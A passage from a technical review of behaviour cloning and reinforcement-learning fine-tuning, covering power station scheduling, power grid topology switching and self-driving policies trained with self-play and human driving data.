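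At a multiple of 1.1, the rule's fuel and start-up costs were 4.1% higher than the optimiser's. Its penalised cost, which also includes charges for unserved demand and surplus power, was 11.1% higher. Both measures are necessary because a policy can save fuel by leaving customers without power.

### From schedules to labels

Each training schedule gives 72 pairs of a state and an action, or 21,600 pairs in all. The state includes each generator's status, the time until it may start or stop, and the forecast for the next 72 hours. The action is a list of 51 ones and zeros. There are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ such lists, far too many for one softmax, so the network gives each generator $i$ its own probability $p_i$ of running. The labels are hard: $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher ran the generator and 0 if it did not. The imitation loss for one hour is then a sum of two-way cross-entropies,

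$$L = -\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

A mask removes illegal choices, so a generator that has to stay on or off contributes nothing to the loss. For the deep Q-learning students, Pramita and O'Sullivan added the large-margin loss on the teacher's decisions.

A clone of the rule can also learn from states that the rule would not have reached. The researchers ran 300 extra episodes in which they randomly flipped 10% of the generators that could legally switch, and labelled each resulting state with the rule's own decision. This works much like one round of DAgger, with random flips in place of the student's mistakes, and it takes almost no computation because the rule is a short formula. The optimiser would have needed a new search from every disturbed state. At the 40 seconds per search that the researchers allowed for the training instances, 21,600 searches could take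 ten days on one processor core. The optimiser's clone was therefore trained only on the optimiser's own schedules.

The loss above penalises leaving out a needed generator and including an unneeded one equally, although the first mistake usually costs far more. Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026) worked on the same competition in *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* and multiplied the loss for missing a needed generator by 1.5. A student that minimises this loss gives a generator a probability above one half whenever the optimiser would run it in more than 40% of similar cases. This correction is mild relative to the difference in cost between the two mistakes.

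### Accurate clones that left demand unserved

Agents trained from scratch ran 25 to 33 generators on average, about twice the optimal number, and spent 39–64% more on fuel and start-ups. Changing the rewards, observations, learning settings or algorithm had little effect. Only masking illegal actions helped, but the best masked agent still ran 25.6 generators.

The clones matched 98.9–99.6% of their teachers' decisions. Each three-day instance has 3,672 decisions, so a clone would make 15 to 40 mistakes per instance if those rates held in use. The optimiser's clone ran 12.9 generators on average, the same as its teacher, and spent 0.9% less. But it often ran the wrong generators and left 2,453 MWh of demand unserved per instance, which incurs a penalty of about 31 million dollars under the reward. Its penalised cost was 253% above the optimum, and it did not fully meet demand in any test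 instance.

Copying the rule was safer than copying the optimiser. The rule's clone had a penalised cost 18.8% above the optimum with a multiple of 1.1, and 103% above it with a multiple of 1.0. One likely reason is that the optimiser keeps little spare capacity. It typically runs only 3% more capacity than net demand because it knows future demand exactly, so a clone that omits one generator from such a schedule has little spare capacity to make up the loss. However, the rule's clones also trained on disturbed states, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from spare capacity.

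Two other entries in the competition had a similar problem when they predicted whole schedules directly. Za'ter and colleagues' network got about 98% of the decisions right, yet only 31.6% of its schedules were feasible. In *Learning to Fix*, which describes the winning method, Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026) found that accepting every prediction of a simple classifier gave 58 feasible schedules out of 525. Some of the infeasible schedules broke the minimum times for staying on or off. The mask in Pramita and O'Sullivan's study prevents this, so the shortfalls of their clones are a separate kind of failure.

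### Standard and conservative fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned the clones with PPO, without keeping an imitation loss. The runs differed in how far and how randomly the student could move.

| Setting | Standard | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Clip range (limit on how far an update is encouraged to change an action's probability) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Entropy bonus (extra reward for randomness) | 0.01 | 0 |
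| Experience per update | 256 steps | 8 parallel runs of 32 steps |

All the students in the next table started from the clone of the rule with a multiple of 1.1 and trained for a million steps on a reward with the extra penalties. The last two columns give the percentage above the optimum.

| Policy | Generators running | Fuel and start-up cost | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-only | 13.8 | 3.8% | 18.8% |
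| Standard fine-tuning | 23.3 | 30.9% | 74% |
| Standard without entropy bonus | 16.8 | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Conservative fine-tuning | 13.8 | 3.6% | 6.9% |

Standard fine-tuning almost erased what the student had copied. The conservative version kept the small fleet and fixed most of the clone's shortfalls. The costs are not quite comparable, because they were measured at the end of training for the two standard versions and at the checkpoint with the best validation score for the conservative one. But the choice of checkpoint cannot explain the difference in drift, because the conservative students' fleets stayed between 13.6 and 14.3 generators throughout training.

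Removing the entropy bonus alone prevented most of the drift. The remaining difference between that version and the conservative one could come from the lower learning rate, the narrower clip range or the parallel runs, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also has no run that combines small steps with an entropy bonus, which would show whether small steps alone are enough to prevent the drift.

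Conservative fine-tuning also repaired the optimiser's clone within 100,000 steps, by adding one or two generators. With the extra penalties in the reward, this student ended 4.1% above the optimum on fuel and start-ups and 10.6% above it on penalised cost. A student that began from the rule did slightly better, at 3.7% and 6.7%, even though the optimiser was the better teacher.

The researchers made further changes only to the policy cloned from the optimiser. They first subtracted the optimiser's cost in the same hour from the policy's cost, which does not change which policy is best but stopped the number of running units from creeping upwards. They then switched to the clean reward, and finally trained with a dispatcher that looks four hours ahead. The final version ended 2.6% above the optimum on fuel and start-ups and 5.2% above it on penalised cost, compared with 10.1% for the best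 version of the rule. It met demand in full on 71% of test instances. Since no policy cloned from the rule received the same changes, the study does not show that the optimiser was needed as a teacher.

### Spare generators as insurance

The agent runs twice as many generators as it needs, even though the reward penalises it for running them. Pramita and O'Sullivan's explanation is that the extra generators protect the agent against shutdowns caused by its own exploration. During training, PPO samples each generator's status from its probability, independently of the others. With 13 generators free to switch and a 2% chance of a random change in each, at least one drops out in 23% of hours, and it then has to stay off for its minimum time.

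Running a spare generator typically costs 1,000 to 3,000 dollars an hour. If a 100-megawatt generator drops out for an hour with nothing to cover it, the unserved demand costs about 1.25 million dollars. A spare at 2,000 dollars an hour is therefore worth running if it prevents such a loss more than once in about 630 hours. Once deployed, the policy takes the more probable option for each generator, so the random dropouts stop, but the spares keep running.

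*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses this mismatch in general. The amount of exploration noise affects both how much experience the student needs and how well its policy performs once the noise is switched off. In experiments with a simulated swimmer, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that the gap between performance with and without noise widens as the noise grows.

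To test the explanation, the researchers first predicted the fleet size for each level of noise by adding random flips to the merit-order rule and finding the size that earned the most reward. They then fine-tuned the optimiser's clone with the best conservative settings, flipping each free generator's decision with the same probability, and evaluated the resulting students without flips.

| Chance of a flip | Predicted generators | Generators after fine-tuning | Penalised cost above the optimum |
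|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 4.5% |
| 0.02 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 27.8 | 19.1 | 62% |

This is good evidence that noise enlarges the fleet, because nothing else changed between the runs. The prediction is accurate for noise levels up to about 0.05 and much too high above that. At 0.2 the fleet was still growing when training stopped, so the small steps may have limited its growth, but at 0.1 it had almost levelled off. At high noise, costs are also nearly the same over a wide range of fleet sizes, so the student would save little by changing its fleet size.

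The explanation also fits a comparison between the rule and the agents trained from scratch on the reward with extra penalties. The rule beat every agent when both acted without noise, but the agents' costs were 16–63% lower than the rule's when both acted with about the same average noise. The comparison with noise somewhat favours the agents, because their randomness falls mostly on generators where their policies are uncertain, while the rule's random flips fall equally on all generators.

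Two results do not match the predictions. An agent trained from scratch without an entropy bonus had so little noise left by the end that it should have run 18 or 19 generators, but it ran 26 or 27. It may have settled on a large fleet early, while its choices were still very random. Deep Q-learning students fine-tuned from a clone of the rule ran about 20 generators during training, even with a flip probability of 0.005, where the prediction is 15. The researchers hypothesise that separate value estimates for each generator favour actions that are safe whatever the other generators do. They did not test a network that chooses the generators one after another, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, which would avoid the independent draws.

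### What the teacher contributed

Agents trained from scratch on the clean reward still ran 28 or 29 generators and spent 43–46% more than the optimum. That reward is the optimiser's own objective, so the failure cannot come from something missing in the reward. In this case, cloning the optimiser mainly solved an exploration problem. The clone started from good schedules and made nearly certain choices, and this narrow exploration was an advantage because it could improve without the random dropouts that make spare generators worthwhile.

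The study therefore offers little evidence about external requirements. The original data include a limit on the output from which a generator may shut down, which would affect 12 of the 51 generators and could have served as a test. But neither the reward nor the optimiser's model includes that limit, so the optimiser's schedules do not reliably respect it and the clone could not learn it from them. Reserve capacity is a similar problem. Real operators need some reserve because forecasts can be wrong, but an optimiser with a perfect forecast does not need any, so its clone learns to schedule without it.

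### Other ways in which fine-tuning erodes a clone

Exploration noise is only one cause of erosion. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied a clone of a rule-based program that plays the dungeon game NetHack. Because of small copying errors, the clone rarely got past the first level. Fine-tuning then adapted the network to that level, and because the clone used the same network for every level, it got worse at later levels before it reached them. This may matter less in power scheduling, where every episode runs for the full 72 hours.

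A penalty for departing from the original clone prevented the loss and doubled the score, from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points. In NetHack, the penalty worked best when applied to the states the student visited. In two other tasks, the pre-trained policy was good only at the later stages, so a penalty on the student's own states made the student copy bad behaviour at the start and failed completely. A penalty on recorded states worked well in those tasks.

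The value estimates can also be at fault. PPO and similar methods train a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and they judge actions against its predictions. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues cloned simulated robot controllers and fine-tuned the clones with PPO. With an untrained critic, performance fell below the expert's early in training on some tasks. Pre-training the critic on returns from the clone's own runs reduced the fall on some of those tasks. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on robot locomotion, adapts the teacher's critic to the cloned policy before changing the policy, then uses a small learning rate and a lower entropy bonus. Pramita and O'Sullivan pre-trained their critic on the teacher's returns. Those returns are far too high for the optimiser's clone, because the teacher never leaves 2,453 MWh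 unserved as the clone does.

*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) reports a more drastic collapse in a simulation of cancer treatment. A dosing rule cured every simulated patient, and so did its clone, but fine-tuning reduced the clone's cure rate to zero within 1,000 updates. The same happened with no entropy bonus, with a different algorithm, and with a penalty for departing from the clone. Afterwards, the critic rated the fine-tuned policy's ineffective dose above the original rule's dose in 96% of the states along a successful treatment. Dimitrov and Spigler regard this as consistent with a faulty critic but not as proof, and the result comes from one tumour model. Still, it shows that removing the entropy bonus, which prevented most of the drift in power scheduling, does not always prevent collapse.

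An imitation loss can itself cause erosion if it has the wrong target. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) considers projects that can no longer use the original data during fine-tuning, for example for privacy reasons. If the imitation loss continues on the data the student now gathers, the student learns to imitate its own recent behaviour. On one simulated robot task, the success rate after fine-tuning was 40% when cloning continued and 85% when the researchers stopped it immediately and froze the cloned model. Making the imitation loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. Freezing helped only when the cloned model could represent several distinct actions for the same state and the student continued to draw on it.

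### Accuracy and safety in a nuclear plant

In power scheduling, a clone's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would meet demand. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and performance in a simulated nuclear reactor. They used no reinforcement learning, so their results reflect imitation alone.

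The reactor has to follow changes in electricity demand, and operators adjust it by adding boron or diluting it. The teacher is an optimiser that plans the next 30 minutes and replans as conditions change. It must keep the balance of power between the two halves of the core within 5 percentage points of a reference value. The student's loss is the distance between its continuous action and the teacher's. This loss does not include the limit, so the student can learn the limit only from the teacher's example.

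The researchers trained four clones on about 80,000 examples and added 100 two-day runs with DAgger. The teacher stayed within the limit in all 1,000 test runs, while the clones did so in 92.2–97.8% of them. The imitation loss tracked running costs well but did not predict these failures. The most accurate clone differed from the teacher's actions by 0.68% and had the lowest cost, but it stayed within the limit in only 95.3% of runs. Two other clones had nearly equal differences of 0.78% and 0.80%, yet they stayed within the limit in 97.8% and 94.1% of runs, respectively. The loss averages over all actions, so it gives little weight to the few moments that determine whether a run is safe. In one failure, for example, rising demand suddenly reversed.

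The clones became much safer when the researchers used their output as the optimiser's first guess and let the optimiser refine it. Three of the four then stayed within the limit in every run, and the fourth did so in 99.6% of runs. Computing time for a two-day run fell from 348 seconds to between 286 and 294. A clone alone needed only about 20 seconds, so adding the optimiser gave up most of the potential time saving.

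A later paper on the same controller, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026), examines demands that even the teacher cannot follow within the limits. The clones' violations were 20–44% larger than the teacher's on familiar kinds of demand, but 10 to 24 times as large on unfamiliar kinds. Clones with an added safety mechanism violated the limits about as much as the teacher on both.

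### Using a clone to speed up the optimiser

A first guess leaves the optimiser free to change every decision, so any guarantee it offers still holds. Fixing some decisions in advance can save more time, but one wrong decision may rule out every good schedule. In *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (2019), learned predictions made the optimiser 4.3 times faster with its guarantees intact and 10.2 times faster without them.

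Pramita and O'Sullivan found that giving the optimiser a first guess saved hardly any time, because the optimiser spends most of its time proving that no better schedule exists. A first guess did improve the schedules found within the 100-second limit. Without one, they cost 2.4% more than the best known schedule on average. The excess was 0.07% with the fine-tuned student's guess and 0.10% with the merit-order rule's guess, so a trained policy is hardly needed for this use. The imitation-only policy was a poor guide, with an excess of 1.5%.

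Fixing decisions in advance saved much more time. The researchers switched a generator off wherever the student gave it a very low probability of running. With the fine-tuned student, the optimiser became 3.8 to 8.5 times faster, depending on the threshold, and its schedules cost 0.10–0.25% more than the best known ones. Fritz and colleagues set a separate threshold for each generator according to how much a wrong decision would cost. This made their optimiser about 21 times faster on average, and it found feasible schedules for 99.8% of test instances. They used the full competition system and a different solver, so the two speedups are not directly comparable.

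The imitation-only policy made the optimiser faster still, but it was less reliable. At a speed-up of 5.7, its worst schedule cost 27.9% more than the best known one, compared with 4.5% for the fine-tuned student at a speed-up of 6.6. The imitation-only policy fixed more decisions, but even when the researchers made it fix the same share as the fine-tuned student, 64%, its average excess cost was three times as high. In a state that the teacher never visited, a clone can assign a near-zero probability to running a generator that the teacher would have run. The fine-tuned student had already been penalised for such mistakes during training.

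## Power grid switching: one correct action or a score for each

In power station scheduling, the optimiser returned one schedule and its clone learned from hard labels. Grid operators also have to reroute power when a line is overloaded, and the usual teacher for that task scores every action it considers before picking the best. Researchers can therefore train one student on the teacher's choices and another on its scores, and compare the two students.

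### Rerouting power inside a substation

RTE, the French grid operator, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. Entrants write an agent that keeps a simulated grid running, typically for a week or a month, in five-minute steps. A line's loading is the flow through it as a percentage of its thermal limit. If the loading stays above 100% for three steps in a row, the simulator disconnects the line. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The episode ends if the failures cut off a load or a generator.

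One remedy is to change the connections inside a substation. Each substation has two busbars, conductors that lines, generators and loads connect to, and power passes only between elements on the same busbar. Moving one end of a line to the other busbar changes the flows across the grid and costs almost nothing, whereas paying generators to change their output is expensive.

The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the count for a substation with $n$ elements, $m$ of which are not lines:

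$$2^{n-1} - (2^m - 1)$$

The first term is half of $2^n$ because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. The second term subtracts the arrangements that leave generators or loads on a busbar with no line. A substation with three lines, a generator and a load has 16 − 3 = 13 arrangements, and one with ten lines, a generator and a load has 2,045. The largest competition grid has 118 substations and about 73,000 arrangements, even if only one substation changes at a time.

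Grid operation competitions have an official score, but it gives little guidance at any single step, so entrants have built rewards from spare line capacity, energy losses or closeness to the normal layout. Van der Sar and colleagues call the reward in grid operation undefined and give this as a reason to use imitation, though "undefined" is too strong for the competitions. The choice of reward made a large difference when Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tried six rewards with the same search-based agent on a 14-substation grid. With one point for each step survived, the agent at its best kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 when the reward was a weighted sum of four goals.

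Real operators also follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid must withstand the loss of any one line. The rewards in the survey do not include this requirement. Several competitions since 2020 have included an opponent that disconnects lines, which gives agents an indirect reason to be cautious.

### The greedy teacher and its students

The teacher is a greedy rule. When any line's loading passes a threshold, often 90% or higher, the rule simulates each candidate action one step ahead and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum loading. It ignores every line except the most heavily loaded one, and everything beyond the next five minutes. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) also found the rule slow on a 14-substation grid, where it took 0.68 seconds per decision and a clone took 0.0006 seconds.

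A team that came second in one track of the 2020 competition used the greedy rule twice. They first ran it on a 36-substation grid with all of the roughly 67,000 possible actions, and kept 208 of the actions it chose. Then they ran the rule again with only those 208 actions and recorded its choice in each state. A network learned to predict the recorded choices, and PPO then fine-tuned that network. The team called the four stages Teacher and Tutor (both the expert controller), Junior (the clone) and Senior (the fine-tuned student).

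Many later entrants copied this pipeline, including the winner and the runner-up in 2023. Van der Sar and colleagues report that eight of 22 solutions used imitation, five of them as a warm start for reinforcement learning. Their overview table marks nine of 26, so the share is about a third either way. A warm start is attractive because the normal layout is usually satisfactory and better ones are rare, and a cloned agent can already make some useful switches. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) point out in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* that agents trained from scratch often learn to do nothing.

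Estimates of how much the cloned start contributes vary widely. Zetto and colleagues ran PPO with the same settings with and without the pipeline, and agents survived for 51% of the maximum with it and 40% without. The pipeline also cut the action set, so cloning may not account for the whole gain. A better-tuned PPO agent with no imitation reached 92%, and the search-based agent reached 98%. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with the margin loss for Q-learning. Their agents survived 6,114 steps on average with demonstrations and 1,878 without. They tested on only ten episodes and trained for a limited time, so the result mainly shows that demonstrations speed up learning.

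It is also unclear how much the reinforcement-learning stage adds to the greedy rule. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) improved the 2020 team's agent and found that it performed similarly to an improved rule-based agent.

### From simulated loadings to soft labels

A hard label keeps only the best action from the greedy rule's simulations. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, used the results of all the simulations. They worked on the 118-substation grid with 2,030 actions, 2,000 from the winner of the 2022 competition and 30 from experts at RTE. In each recorded state, they scored each action as 1 minus the maximum loading it would leave, then used a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 to turn the scores into a soft label. The teacher had already run the simulations, so the soft labels took almost no extra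 computation.

At this temperature, each additional percentage point of loading divides an action's probability by about 2.7. If there were only three actions and they left the worst line at 85%, 86% and 90%, their probabilities would be 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. With 2,030 actions the label can be much flatter, because many switches are far from the overload and barely affect it. If one action brought the worst line down to 88% and all the others left it at 93%, the best action would get a probability of only 0.07, though that is about 150 times the probability of any other.

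A flat label does less harm here than it would if the agent sampled its actions, because the agent uses only the ranking of the network's outputs, and checking actions in a simulator catches many bad predictions. When a line's loading passes 90%, the agent simulates the actions in ranked order and takes the first that brings the maximum loading below 90%. If none succeeds, it takes no action. The agent is not a pure clone because it relies on this simulation, and it uses no reinforcement learning.

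Hassouna and colleagues trained a feedforward network and a graph attention network on each kind of label. The graph attention network treats every load, generator, battery and line end as a node and links the nodes that are electrically connected. In each of its four layers, a node combines information from its neighbours using learned weights, so a heavily loaded line can get more weight than an idle one. The network then pools all the nodes into a single description of the grid and uses this to predict probabilities for the 2,030 actions.

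### Separating the labels from the other changes

The tests used 52 one-week scenarios, each 2,016 steps long, with 20 random seeds. The competition score is 0 for an agent that does nothing and 80 for one that completes every scenario. The last 20 points depend on energy losses and operating costs.

| Agent | Mean score | Median survival (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy teacher | 37.9 | 1,014 |
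| Hard labels, feedforward network | 37.5 | 1,020 |
| Hard labels, graph network | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Soft labels, feedforward network | 40.7 | 1,113 |
| Soft labels, graph network | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| Soft labels, graph network, contingency check | 44.4 | 1,299 |
| Earlier agent: clone, then PPO | 39.4 | 1,026 |
| Earlier agent: the same, plus a search for stable layouts | 41.8 | 1,263 |

Hassouna and colleagues report as their main result a 17% improvement on the teacher, from 37.9 to 44.4 points. This combines the effects of the labels, the network and the contingency check, which simulates line failures before the agent acts. Replacing hard labels with soft ones added 3.2 points with the feedforward network and 5.6 with the graph network. Replacing the feedforward network with the graph network added 0.7 points with hard labels and 3.1 with soft ones. The contingency check added 0.6 points.

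The scores had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. If that is the spread across the 20 seeds and the seeds are independent, the difference between two agents' mean scores has a standard error of a little over one point. The benefit of soft labels is then fairly clear with either network. The graph network's benefit is clear only with soft labels, and the check's 0.6-point gain could be due to chance. The check did more for typical survival, raising the median of the scenarios' median survival times from 1,479 to 1,566 steps.

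The two earlier agents in the table benefit from a software fix that Hassouna and colleagues also applied to their own agents and the greedy teacher. The simulator had been rejecting any action that assigned a busbar to a disconnected line, which could block every switch at the substations at both ends of the line. The fix alone raised the first agent's score from 37.1 to 39.4 and the second's from 41.3 to 41.8. With the fix, their medians across scenarios were 1,468 and 1,494 steps, about the same as the soft-label agent's without the contingency check. The soft-label agent's lead over reinforcement learning is therefore smaller than its lead over the teacher, and it disappears when the comparison uses median steps.

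A graph network does not always improve accuracy. De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that a graph network with links only between connected elements was less accurate than a feedforward network (73.0% against 76.6%). It had no direct links between elements on different busbars of the same substation, although a switch would connect those elements. Adding the missing links raised accuracy to 78.5%. De Jong and colleagues suggest that putting ordinary layers after the graph layers, as Hassouna and colleagues did, may reduce the problem.

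### Why the scores taught more than the choices

A hard-label clone is trained to reproduce the teacher's choices, including those that look good for only five minutes. Suppose action A leaves the most heavily loaded line at 85.0% and action B leaves it at 85.1%. The hard label treats B as completely wrong, while the soft label gives A 0.52 and B 0.48. If small changes in the forecast often reverse the order, a hard-label student with enough data would also learn to split its probability. But if A is always slightly better, no amount of hard-labelled data will show that B is nearly as good.

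This matters when B is useful in many states and A in only a few. An action that often comes a close second may never appear in the hard labels, but a student trained on soft labels can learn to rank it highly. Hassouna and colleagues think their student improved because it favoured actions that work across many states over the teacher's top choice in a given state. This explanation fits the results, but they used only one temperature and did not compare their labels with hard labels softened at random. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the scores themselves.

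Earlier results on the 14-substation grid also suggest that several actions are often acceptable. The hard-label clones of de Jong and colleagues agreed with the teacher in only 76% of test states. In a sample of states, they agreed with it 93% of the time when the most similar state had the same label and 44% of the time when it had a different one. Yet the clones completed 96% of days without line outages, so many of their disagreements with the teacher must have been harmless.

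Those experiments also show that a student trained on hard labels can outperform its teacher. One hybrid agent followed the clone, checked its actions by simulation and switched to the greedy rule when a line's load passed 100%. With unplanned outages, it completed 93.8% of days, compared with 81.8% for the greedy rule alone. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the clone did well because it rarely predicted unusual actions, and common actions tend to be more robust. The clone had also learned from a second, more cautious teacher, which could explain part of the gain.

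### Learning a precaution from a teacher

The greedy rule simulates an intact grid, so its scores don't account for the N-1 rule. Hassouna and colleagues therefore added a contingency check at run time. It simulates the network's ten highest-ranked actions with one line out of service at a time and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. The check excludes one line whose loss always causes a cascade. If every candidate would lead to an overload after some failure, the agent compares loadings on the intact grid instead.

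The alternative is a teacher that takes the precaution itself. De Jong and colleagues' second teacher simulates line failures for each action, which takes 4.7 seconds per decision. It completed 92.4% of days with unplanned outages. A clone trained partly on its choices ran no simulations and completed 86.3%, compared with 81.8% for the greedy rule. The clone therefore seems to have learned some of the teacher's caution from the labels, while using a tiny fraction of the computing time.

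The comparison has two weaknesses. The clone also learned from greedy decisions on grids with one line already out, which is useful training for outages. The researchers had removed the days on which a teacher failed, so the clone learned only from successful examples. A clone trained on the cautious teacher alone would make the comparison clearer.

The improved pipeline in *Managing power grids through topology actions* used a teacher that considers line failures, and then trained the agent with PPO. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the reward depended on line loading and penalised illegal actions and blackouts, and the agent scored 49.1, up from 46.9 for the original agent. The new agent also had more actions and returned the grid to its normal layout when it was safe, so the higher score does not show whether PPO preserved the caution about line failures learned from the teacher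 or whether the other changes made up for its loss.

### The teacher's blind spots

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, object that a reduced action set and labels prepared in advance both introduce bias. The 2,030 actions above are less than 3% of those on the full grid. If the greedy rule never favours an action, the student may be unable to take it, however long it trains. Soft labels do not help, because they score only the actions in the set. Van der Sar and colleagues raise the related concern that an action may look poor alone but be valuable when a second action follows it.

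Some evidence supports the objection. Zetto and colleagues found that their search-based agent learned faster and more reliably with all 203 distinct actions on the 14-substation grid than with sets of 142 or 82. The evidence is indirect, because those smaller sets came from rules about how many lines each busbar must have, not from greedy selection. Reducing the action set may still help overall on large grids. One team came third in 2021 with the full set and won in 2022 after cutting it to 2,000 actions, though it had made other improvements too.

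Labelled data can also leave out situations that arise later. In the 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, the best graph network's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 65.1% when the outages involved lines that had always been in service in its training data. A feedforward network's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 34.7%. The effect on operation was smaller. Without simulation, the graph network completed 88% of days with these unfamiliar outages, compared with 93% for a network trained on them.

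Dogoulis and Cordy replace the fixed set with one that changes with the state of the grid. They first train a graph network on simulated outcomes to predict the maximum loading after any action. When the grid is in danger, this network scores all the feasible actions and keeps the best 64 or 512, depending on the grid. A second network, trained with PPO, then chooses among them with probabilities

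$$p(a) \propto e^{\ell(a)}\,e^{-\beta\,\hat\rho(a)/\tau}$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the second network's score for action $a$, $\hat\rho(a)$ is the predicted loading, $\tau$ is a temperature and $\beta$ sets the weight of the prediction. The second factor is a prior based on the grid's physics. It resembles the soft labels of Hassouna and colleagues, but it remains part of the policy after training. PPO therefore cannot erase it the way fine-tuning can erase behaviour learned by cloning, although the second network can learn scores large enough to outweigh it.

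In tests on five unseen one-week episodes per grid, the agent matched the greedy rule on the 14-substation grid and survived the full week. On the 36-substation grid, it earned 94.6% of the greedy rule's reward and took 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 184 for the greedy rule. PPO without the prior did worse on both grids.

On the hardest grid, with 118 substations and an opponent, the agent survived 435 steps on average, compared with 113 for PPO without the prior. But a version of the 2023 winner limited to switching actions, built with the pipeline of greedy action reduction, cloning and PPO, survived 718. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to their agent's limit of one switch per step, where the rules allowed several. Their prior also shares a weakness with the greedy rule, because it predicts the loading only one step ahead. An action whose benefit comes later can still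 be left off the shortlist, in which case PPO never tries it.

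## Driving: cloned human habits added to a sparse reward

The teachers for power grids were computer programs, so a cloned policy could learn a precaution from them only if someone had programmed it in. Human drivers follow conventions that nobody has fully written down, such as who goes first at a narrow gap or how much room to leave when merging. A self-driving car has to follow these conventions too, because other drivers rely on them. A reward for arriving without a crash does not include them, so driving is the clearest case so far of an external requirement.

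Researchers often train driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulated scene. The copies only need to be compatible with one another. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that nothing in this training makes the cars favour one side of the road. The cars may also drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

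In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a map of Tartu, Estonia, to set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had found a way to settle who went first that worked among themselves but apparently ignored the line.

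### Writing the conventions into the reward

One remedy is to add more terms to the reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) use nine terms in GIGAFLOW, a self-play simulator built at Apple. They reward cars for reaching waypoints, keeping to their lane and moving forward, and penalise collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time taken. Each car gets its own random weights for most of these terms, so the traffic ranges from cautious to reckless.

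The reward needed other adjustments. The time penalty stops while a car is stationary, so that cars will wait. Red lights last at most 10 seconds in training, because with discounting a long wait could make running the light worthwhile. Some cars occasionally brake without warning or fail to detect other vehicles, which teaches the rest to drive defensively. After training on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human data, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in simulation and beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a similar one.

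Every added term is also a proxy that a policy may exploit. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for touching a stop line while the light was red, but the line crossed only the lane entering the junction. Some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. These detours made up about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. The loophole may be avoidable, since GIGAFLOW's policy rarely ran red lights under a reward that Sisask and colleagues believe was very similar. GIGAFLOW's network was about ten times larger.

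Giving way is harder to reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line, so they cannot write a reward term for it. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

### A teacher that exists only as recordings

This approach learns from recorded human driving. Both studies that follow use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 9-second traffic scenes from US cities, sampled ten times a second by cars with sensors. DAgger is impossible here because nobody can ask the recorded drivers what they would have done in other states. The recordings also contain positions and speeds rather than pedal and steering commands, so an engineer has to infer the actions before cloning them. But because the drivers were dealing with other people, the data contain the conventions they followed, including any that nobody could state.

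Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method, Human-Regularized PPO, infers the actions with a bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. For each pair of successive moments, it finds the acceleration and steering angle that would produce the recorded motion. It then rounds these to a grid of 21 accelerations and 31 steering angles, which gives 651 possible actions.

This process introduced errors before any learning began. When the simulator replayed the recording car's inferred actions, the car reached its recorded destination in 85.7% of scenes before rounding and 78.0% after. Randomly chosen vehicles, whose recorded positions are noisier, reached theirs in 67.9% of scenes after rounding. The researchers therefore cloned only the recording car, using 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving.

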